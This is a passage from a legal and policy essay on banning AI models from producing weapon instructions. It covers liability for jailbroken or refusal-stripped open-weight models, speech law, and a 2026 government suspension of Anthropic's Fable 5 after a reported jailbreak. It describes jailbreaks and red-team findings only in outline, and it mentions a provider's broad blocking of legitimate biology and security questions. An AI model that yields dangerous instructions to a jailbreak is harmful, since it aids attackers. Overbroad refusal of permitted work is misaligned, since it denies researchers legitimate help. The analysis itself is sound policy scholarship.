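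The broad reading would make a provider's own safety testing unlawful whenever it elicited the forbidden instructions. SB 53 avoids a similar problem because its definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available mainly for evaluation. A ban could copy this exemption, but the exemption would not cover GAO's covert test of ordinary consumer products. The provider would have broken the law even though only an investigator would have received the instructions.

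Open-weight models raise the question of who is responsible for an altered copy. Suppose a developer publishes a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, and a stranger removes the refusals and offers the altered copy online. The developer's liability depends on whether the words "that model" cover the copy. One reader would call the copy a new model and hold the stranger responsible as its provider. Another would say that nearly all the copy's knowledge came from the original, and that the developer allowed such alterations by publishing the weights.

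SB 1047 addressed this with the term "covered model derivative". The original developer generally remained responsible for altered copies, but anyone who retrained one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million became its developer. In June 2024, when the bill had only the computing threshold, the Assembly committee doubted that developers could meet this responsibility. The threshold was 30% of the computing required for a model to be covered, but small amounts of retraining can change a model's behaviour. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to have an effect. That is roughly 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

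The final bill also contained what looks like a drafting error. It counted a retrained copy as a derivative if the retraining stayed below the computing threshold but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this clause excludes a copy retrained for a few hundred dollars, even though retraining a model that cheaply is the most likely way to remove its refusals. A court might follow the literal words, or it might decide that the copy was still the original covered model or that the legislature had obviously meant to include it.

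The first RAISE Act treated intervention by other people differently. It held a developer responsible for harm by a third party only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower liability standard than California's. A developer that foresaw someone removing its model's refusals could still argue that a mass killing was not a probable result, so the ban might rarely apply to open-weight models.

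In the last case, the user has half of a plan and asks the model for the other half, and neither half would work alone. A reader who emphasises "precise instructions" would say that the model gave only a fragment, perhaps an ordinary answer to a technical question. A reader who emphasises "materially enable" would say that the missing half was all the user still needed. The result would probably change if the ban used SB 53's "expert-level assistance" instead, because assistance can be partial, while "instructions" suggests something closer to a whole procedure.

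The model might have supplied its half in answer to a question that gave no hint of the user's plan. The ban as drafted does not require the provider to know what the user already has, so on the second reading the same answer could be lawful for one user and unlawful for another. If the first half came from a different company's model, both companies might be liable or neither. SB 1047 did not count harm from a covered model combined with other software unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm, but it had no equivalent rule for a model combined with a knowledgeable person.

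### The reply that law can live with vague standards

Defenders of a ban can reply that these difficulties are normal, and that "precise" and "materially" need not have exact definitions in advance. California's general rule on negligence, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis of SB 1047, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". No statute could list everything this requires of drivers, surgeons and builders, yet courts apply the rule every day. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that the first RAISE Act similarly left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation.

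This reply is strong where the dispute is about degree. A regulator could publish examples of compiled plans that count as new information, or keep a list of substances for which even partial instructions are unlawful, which could start from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such guidance can change faster than a statute. New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). SB 53 helps less, because it asks California's Department of Technology only to recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers it covers, and not to the meaning of "expert-level assistance."

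Courts, however, need cases to develop a standard. They have learned what careful driving means from a vast number of accidents. Attacks that kill more than 50 people with a model's help would, one hopes, almost never happen. A ban on output would give courts more cases, since it would apply even when no attack followed. But in the early cases, courts would have to interpret the ban's vaguest words before anyone had clarified them. The evidence would also often be too dangerous to publish, so other providers might learn little from the rulings.

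Unlike a driver, who can judge each situation as it arises, a provider must build its interpretation of the standard into classifiers that screen enormous numbers of requests. If the penalty is high and the standard's meaning is uncertain, the safest course is to block anything that might be unlawful. Anthropic's broad blocking of biology and security questions at the launch of Fable 5, which no statute required, suggests how this would affect researchers.

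Regulators and judges are also less suited to deciding who should be responsible for an altered open-weight model, because that decision affects whether companies can publish powerful models at all. Using a word such as "reasonable" in the statute would only postpone the decision. A legislature that wants a ban would do better to assign responsibility in the statute and leave the finer judgements about form and detail to a regulator with access to technical experts.

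## How the law treats instructions for crime, and whether AI output is speech

A ban on model output would be new, but legislatures and courts have dealt with written instructions for crime for decades. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what they can forbid. To punish someone for a dangerous text, American law usually requires that the person intended or knew that somebody would use it to commit a crime.

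### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

Hours after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to outlaw such instruction, but Congress took four years to pass the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), House and Senate negotiators removed it from three bills, and the delay was partly due to First Amendment concerns. In 1997 a Justice Department study found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions from reference books and the internet, and that existing law left gaps. The department warned that the First Amendment would not allow an indiscriminate ban.

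The law that finally passed in 1999 is section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. It creates two offences:

1. teaching people how to make or use explosives, other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or spreading information on the subject, with the intent that someone use this for a federal crime of violence;
2. teaching or informing a particular person in the same way, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

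The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. Companies can commit both offences, and face fines of up to $500,000.

Section 842(p) has none of the limits that make a ban on precise instructions so hard to draft. It does not require precision, and it covers information about manufacture or use "in whole or in part", so a fragment can be enough. It has no exclusion for public information and no minimum number of deaths. Whether sharing the information is a crime depends almost entirely on the person's state of mind (mens rea). A lecture on explosives is lawful at a mining college, but the same lecture is a crime if the lecturer knows that the listener is planning a bombing. The law covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as ordinary bombs, but not cyberattacks.

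### Advocacy, instruction and intent

The leading case on speech about crime is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke of possible revenge against the government at a filmed rally, and Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

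If this test applied to instructions, it would protect nearly all of them, since a recipe may not urge anyone to act and a reader may take months to use it. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court added that the government may not prohibit speech merely because it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time". This is a problem for supporters of a ban on output, because uplift is an increase in someone's chance of success.

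Lower courts have given less protection to people who teach others how to commit a specific crime. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1972 case in which a defendant taught a group to build bombs for an expected civil disorder, and a 1982 case in which instructions helped a particular person make illegal drugs. Both courts rejected defences based on *Brandenburg*.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) extended this approach to a book on general sale. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland, following many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim that Paladin had aided and abetted the murders. But for the purposes of the case, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended to help criminals and knew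 some would use the book to plan murders. The court thought a jury could have found intent without this concession, but warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability if a publisher merely knew that readers could misuse a book. The case settled before trial.

Publishers without criminal intent have fared much better in court. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), describes two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because the threat of lawsuits could discourage people from sharing ideas. FIRE thinks this reasoning should also protect chatbots' practical advice.

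*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest American precedent for suppressing technical information because of its content. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of information about nuclear weapons, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The judge doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, but he thought its new arrangement of mostly public facts might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, a form of what is now called uplift.

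A legislator could cite the case to show that a court may restrict a compilation even if its author has no criminal purpose. But the case is a weak precedent because it produced only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute forbids knowingly giving such organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the government could apply the statute to this teaching. The statute did not require that the activists intend to support terrorism, only that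 they know the organisation was on the list or engaged in terrorism.

*Holder* allows the government to restrict instruction because of who receives it, but only when the help is given in coordination with a listed organisation. A provider could violate the statute by knowingly selling its services to such a group, but would normally lack the necessary knowledge if an anonymous customer turned out to belong to one.

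### Possessing information in the United Kingdom

In British law, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that they must prove that the defendant had control of the material and knew what kind of information it contained. The Lords also narrowed the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes everyday items such as street maps. Once a defendant produces some evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. The statute now lists journalism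 and academic research as examples of reasonable excuses.

A user who jailbreaks a model and keeps its instructions for a bomb could therefore commit an offence in Britain without planning an attack. In the United States, section 842(p) would not apply to the same user, because it punishes only people who give instructions. Section 58 shows that a legislature can restrict dangerous information without requiring criminal intent, but people with innocent reasons must then rely on an excuse. An American court would probably see this as a burden on free speech. Section 58 is also a poor model for a ban that applies to AI providers, because a company that stores millions of conversations seldom knows what any particular one contains.

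### Who gives the instructions after a jailbreak

Most of these laws assume that someone chose to write, teach or keep the instructions. When a model produces them in response to a jailbreak, the law could attribute them to the user, the provider or no one.

Users who jailbreak a model to get forbidden instructions generally do not already have them, so it would be odd to say that they taught themselves. A user becomes a distributor only by passing the answer on. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime as if they had committed it directly. Someone who runs a jailbroken model as a service for people planning attacks could therefore be guilty even though software wrote the instructions.

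There is a reasonable case for treating the provider as the distributor, because its servers compose the answer and send it to the user, whereas a search engine mostly points to text that other people wrote. Section 842(p) covers distribution "by any means", and courts have treated electronic transmission as distribution under other laws. The provider may therefore have performed the forbidden act, but it tried to prevent that act and did not know it was happening.

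The remaining possibility is that nobody gave the instructions in the sense that criminal law requires. The model composed them, but it is not a legal person. Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation* lists a paper in which the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require. If they are right, a model can produce a text that would be criminal if a person wrote it, and perhaps no one is guilty of producing it.

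Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI*. He had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of a student whom prosecutors accuse of killing two people at Florida State University. The student, who has pleaded not guilty, had asked about the lethality of certain shotgun shells and the busiest time at the student union. Uthmeier said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence.

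The comparison with a person assumes knowledge and intent, which prosecutors would have to prove. A shop assistant who explains what a shotgun shell does is not an accomplice to murder unless the assistant knows the customer plans to kill someone and means to help. Someone who had read the whole conversation might have guessed the user's plan, but ChatGPT could answer without anyone at OpenAI reading it. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

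### What the provider knew

If a user jailbroke a hosted model, got instructions for a chemical weapon and was arrested with them, prosecutors would have to overcome several obstacles to convict the provider under section 842(p).

1. A company has no mind of its own, so a court looks at what its employees and other agents knew and intended in their work.
2. No employee wrote the answer, and probably none read it. The model may have computed that the request was dangerous, but a model is not an employee, and a court would be unlikely to treat its calculations as the company's knowledge.
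3. The employees' intentions point the other way. They prohibited such requests, trained the model to refuse them and built classifiers to block them.
4. The employees knew that some users are dangerous, but the second offence in section 842(p) requires knowledge that this particular recipient intended a violent crime.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of general knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case. Relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State argued that social media companies had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack, even though they knew the group was among their users.

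A provider's legal position weakens once its staff learn of a specific jailbreak. The law distinguishes intent and knowledge from recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial risk without good reason.

| What the provider's staff know | Intent to help a crime | Knowledge of this user's plan | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may find a jailbreak | No | No | Unlikely if safeguards are serious |
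| A universal jailbreak works, and they could repair the weakness but do not | No | No | Likely |
| A user has announced an attack and is getting help, and they leave the account open | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| A group plans attacks, and they sell it an unprotected model for that purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A provider that leaves a known jailbreak unrepaired may look reckless, but section 842(p) does not punish recklessness. Its staff would know that the model gives forbidden answers to anyone who uses the technique, but not who is using it or why. Deliberate inaction could still become evidence of knowledge. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This might cover a company that switched off its monitoring to avoid seeing what users did with a reported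 jailbreak, but probably not one that was slow to repair the weakness.

Actual knowledge of a user's plan is more likely to come from monitoring. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the person later suspected of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not alert the police. The flag shows that a provider can hold information that would matter to a prosecutor, though it does not prove that anyone understood what the user intended. Some courts also combine what different employees know, so a company might be at legal risk if its security team knew of the jailbreak and its monitoring team had read the threats.

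A law that punishes only knowing conduct therefore makes it easier for a provider to become guilty the more closely it watches its users, because watching gives it more knowledge. A provider that hardly looks is safer, unless prosecutors can prove that it avoided looking on purpose. A legislature could correct this by also punishing recklessness, but then it would have to rely less on criminal intent to satisfy the First Amendment.

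The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting raise similar questions in civil law, where plaintiffs do not have to prove a crime. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes another motion, in which the company argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information.

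### Is a model's answer speech?

The First Amendment matters to a ban only if a model's answers count as speech, or if restricting them restricts somebody else's speech. If either is true, a ban on particular content would normally face strict scrutiny. According to AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, the government would have to show a compelling interest and prove that the law was the least restrictive way to serve it, which it rarely manages to do. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, but it would be much harder to prove that a less restrictive measure, such as limiting access to the riskiest capabilities, would not work as well.

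The case for protection does not depend on models having rights. Volokh, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, an article with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023), locates the rights in the people at either end:

1. A model's creators have a right to speak, and its output may be a form of their speech.
2. Users have a right to receive information, and to use a model to express themselves.
3. A restriction on the output interferes with these rights, even though the model itself has none.

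Volokh and his co-authors think the users' rights probably matter more. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. But Volokh accepts in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that existing First Amendment exceptions, such as the one for defamation, also apply to AI output.

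A jailbreak weakens the argument from the creators' rights, because a provider that trained its model to refuse a request and built a classifier to block the answer can hardly claim that the answer was its own message. It also complicates the argument from the users' rights, because the Supreme Court wrote in 1976 that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". The foreign publishers in *Lamont* wanted Americans to read their work, whereas the provider of a jailbroken model did not want the user to get the answer.

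A provider weakens both defences if it claims the output as its own speech and also denies mens rea. The first defence requires arguing that the output expresses the provider's choices, and the second that the provider neither chose nor knew what the model wrote. Both can be true, since a company may shape a model's general character without choosing every answer. A provider can avoid the conflict by relying only on its users' right to receive information.

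Salib (2024) argues against protection:

1. The First Amendment protects speech because someone is communicating.
2. When a model produces an answer, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating: the model has no such rights, the developer does not know what the answer will be, and the user is asking and not telling.
3. The answer is therefore not anyone's protected speech.

Others reach the same conclusion differently. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that advanced models have no intention to communicate, according to Lawfare. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that other scholars propose a "speech certainty" test, under which something is speech only if the speaker knew what he said when he said it. This test would deny protection to the output of most machine-learning systems, which could include translations and search results that people use to find and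 understand political news.

The best objection to all these views is that they could also let the government control political content. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that a government could then require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Even if no one was communicating through the chatbot, such a law would control what people can read about a political question, which is what the First Amendment exists to prevent. Salib's argument is more persuasive for a nerve gas recipe than for a chatbot's summary of an election, but its premises apply equally to both.

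Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes a compromise in which courts would examine how much people contributed to each system, including how much of its training data they wrote and how far prompts shaped the result. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots still have enough human input to qualify for protection. The test's weakness is that it measures a system's origins, so two answers from the same system would get the same protection even if one explained a law and the other a weapon.

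### Garcia and the cases that followed

In 2025 a federal court in Florida became one of the first to consider whether AI output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, a frequent user, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots with characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech.

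Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She wrote that the company had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to try again with better arguments, although some reports presented this as a ruling that chatbots' output is not speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, finds this combination strange, since the company could defend its users' access to speech that the court had not accepted as speech.

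Critics objected strongly. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by TechFreedom, an organisation that campaigns for that protection, calls the ruling contrary to "law and logic". No higher court reviewed it. The parties settled, and Conway confirmed the dismissal in January 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. The ruling does not bind other judges because it is a preliminary decision by a trial court.

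Courts may also try to avoid the question by separating a product's design from its content. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge based liability on the platforms' design features, regardless of the content they carried. Plaintiffs suing AI companies will probably make a similar argument, but the distinction offers little help to supporters of a ban on precise instructions, because the ban would target the content of the answer.

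The Florida State University cases may produce a more relevant decision. A widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Whether AI output is speech hardly matters when someone deliberately helps with a crime, because the First Amendment would not protect a person who gave that help in words. The question matters most when a provider tried to stop its model from giving the instructions. In that case the government cannot point to criminal intent, and if the output is speech, the government must justify the ban by the danger of the content alone.

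### Vagueness and overbreadth

A provider could challenge a ban on "precise instructions" before anyone enforced it by arguing that the ban is vague and overbroad, two claims that lawyers often raise together. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide for themselves. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can legitimately forbid. Even a clear law can be overbroad. For example, a ban on every mention of explosives would be easy to understand but would outlaw many chemistry lessons.

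Overbreadth also depends more than vagueness on whether model output is speech. It is a First Amendment doctrine, so it would largely disappear if model output were not speech and users had no right to receive it. The rule against vague laws comes from the right to due process and applies to laws on any subject, though courts demand more clarity when a law affects speech. A ban could therefore fail for vagueness even if Salib is right.

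The strongest vagueness complaint would concern words such as "precise" and "materially enable", which have no settled meaning. The government could partly answer it by citing *Holder*. The activists in that case had argued that "training" and "expert advice or assistance" were too vague, and an appeals court had agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had defined the terms. Training, for example, meant teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The Court also noted that the activists' own plans clearly fell within the statute. Similarly, a provider whose model had written a complete procedure for making a nerve agent could not easily complain that "precise" was unclear in borderline cases.

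Courts can be much less forgiving of vague wording. Section 842(p) depends on the federal definition of a "crime of violence", which includes serious crimes that by their nature involve a substantial risk of physical force. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that this part of the definition was too vague, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on answers that "could" enable an attack might likewise lead judges to imagine a typical attacker and guess what that person could do with the text.

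Overbreadth would be a more serious problem for a ban covering all subjects, because the ban would reach dual-use answers that software engineers and vaccine researchers need. A court would compare those answers with the small number that really help an attacker, and legitimate users probably far outnumber criminals in both fields.

An intent requirement addresses both objections. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a man convicted of encouraging illegal immigration argued that the statute was overbroad because it could also punish ordinary advice and sympathy. The Supreme Court upheld the statute, reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or assist specific unlawful acts. Intent also reduces vagueness, because people who mean to help with a crime can hardly claim to be surprised that their help is illegal. But a ban that required intent would not cover almost any provider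 whose model had been jailbroken, and it would add little to section 842(p) except coverage of cyberattacks.

A law aimed at providers would work better if it covered a narrow subject. Congress could list particular weapons and forbid only instructions for the steps that make them work, with exemptions for authorised research and defence. Such instructions have almost no innocent use, so the ban would restrict little protected speech. Publishing the list would give providers fair warning. This approach works less well for explosives and much of chemistry, where even FAR.AI's experts disagreed about legitimate uses, and worst for cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders need the same text.

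Congress could also require that the provider knew of the weakness, rather than of the user's plan. The offence would be leaving open a jailbreak that the provider had confirmed and could repair, and that produced information on the list. A provider would know when it risked breaking the law, and prosecutors would not have to prove what any user intended. No American court has ruled on such an offence, and it would do nothing about the first person to use a new jailbreak.

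## What duty the law can impose on a provider

One way to regulate the provider instead of the user is to punish it for leaving a confirmed jailbreak open. A legislature could also make the provider liable for every forbidden answer, have its precautions judged after something goes wrong, prescribe procedures, require tests before release, or let officials order a model off the market. The choice among these rules matters most for a provider that has good safeguards but still gives someone a dangerous answer.

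### One incident under five duties

Suppose a company hosts a model whose safeguards block 99.9% of harmful requests. On March 1 an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. The company confirms it on March 4 and trains a new classifier, which is ready on March 31. Until then it could block nearly all chemistry questions, but it decides that students and laboratories would lose too much. On March 20 a user who found the technique on a forum gets workable instructions for a chemical weapon. The police arrest him before he acts on them, so nobody is hurt.

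| Duty | Is the company liable? | What it would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban with strict liability | Yes, as soon as the user receives the answer | Block whole subjects, or serve only verified customers |
| Reasonable care | Perhaps, if a regulator can sue; no private person has an injury to sue over | Respond faster to reports, with a temporary block if necessary |
| Required process | Only if it broke its own plan or a reporting rule | Follow the plan, or promise less in it |
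| Testing or approval before release | No, unless it misled the testers or broke a condition | Test for longer and release later |
| Withdrawal by order | Only if it disobeys an order | Keep officials informed and prepare to restrict the model quickly |

Under an absolute ban, the 99.9% success rate is no defence, though a court might consider it when setting the fine. The high-traffic provider in the earlier example still missed about one harmful request a day with safeguards this good. At a fine of $1 million per answer, it would owe about $365 million a year if the authorities found every violation, and $3.65 million if they found one in a hundred. The best evidence would be in the provider's own records, so the provider would have a reason not to search them unless the statute reduced the fine for self-reported violations.

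American courts have long applied strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives, because the danger remains even when the blaster is careful. AI providers are in a similar position, since no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. But a blaster pays only for the damage the blasting causes, so the amount roughly matches the harm. A ban on instructions for harm would impose a fine even if nobody was hurt, and legislators would have to guess the right amount. They could limit liability to actual attacks, but the damages from a large attack might far exceed what the company could pay, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one.

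Reasonable care depends on what a precaution costs compared with the harm it is likely to prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that blocking chemistry questions from March 4 to March 31 would have cost the company and its customers $300,000, and that an attack would do $5 billion of damage. If the open jailbreak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack in that time, *P* × *L* is $500,000 and the company should have blocked the questions. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, *P* × *L* is only $50,000 and waiting was reasonable. The experiments on uplift cannot tell a court which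 figure is closer to the truth. It would probably rely on simpler facts, such as how quickly the company had repaired earlier jailbreaks and what its competitors did.

Negligence also covers dangers that a company should have known about. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI by email in October 2025, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. A company accused of negligence could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had read such a message, but a law that punishes only knowing conduct might not apply to the company in that case.

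Liability for negligence can also discourage companies from keeping records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because plaintiffs could use the documents against them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company. The clearinghouse would also give courts a reliable record of when each company learned of a weakness.

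If the law required a process, liability would depend largely on the company's own documents. If the company promised in its safety plan to repair a confirmed universal jailbreak within 14 days, it broke that promise on March 18, two days before the user got the answer. If it promised only a prompt response, a violation would be hard to prove. Under the current state laws, the company would probably have no incident to report, since nobody was hurt.

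Testing before release would not have caught a technique that someone discovered later, and the testers might well have approved a model that blocked 99.9% of harmful requests. But a regulator could make rapid repair a continuing condition of its approval, much as drug regulators require manufacturers to report side effects.

A withdrawal order would have stopped the jailbreak as soon as the company obeyed. But officials would first have had to learn of the jailbreak, and every legitimate user would also have lost access to the model.

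### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government used such an order in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported their jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the researchers' report on June 11. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

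On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut down both models for everyone.

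The government had serious reasons to act. Anthropic itself had described the underlying model's hacking skills as too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept those skills from Fable 5's users. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused.

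Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The White House said a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that a jailbreak was possible, and that it had not honoured a recent executive order on cybersecurity. When Axios asked about rival models, an official replied that none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

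Anthropic disputed much of this. It said the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem or resisted cutting off the foreign customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, previously known flaws.

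### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic and the government were partly judging different things. The company looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials worried about what a better jailbreak might obtain.

Anthropic had the stronger case about what the researchers had obtained. It reports that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. It also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that she concluded Fable 5 had done the ordinary work of finding, repairing and testing flaws, and that removing this ability would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the reviewer, so neither source is fully independent, but other researchers could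 repeat the tests on the public models.

Findings from the UK AI Security Institute partly supported the officials' broader worry. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that extracted malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as saying that after two more days it sometimes worked for multi-step attacks that used tools. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, so his account is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had yet found one. But these findings do not explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models, since the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025.

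More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 could do the same, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They also considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The letter is persuasive about the task in Amazon's report but less so about Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, because Anthropic itself says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model".

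### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

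Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in a group of countries including Russia and China. This regulation fits the order poorly because the order covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military use the models would serve. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

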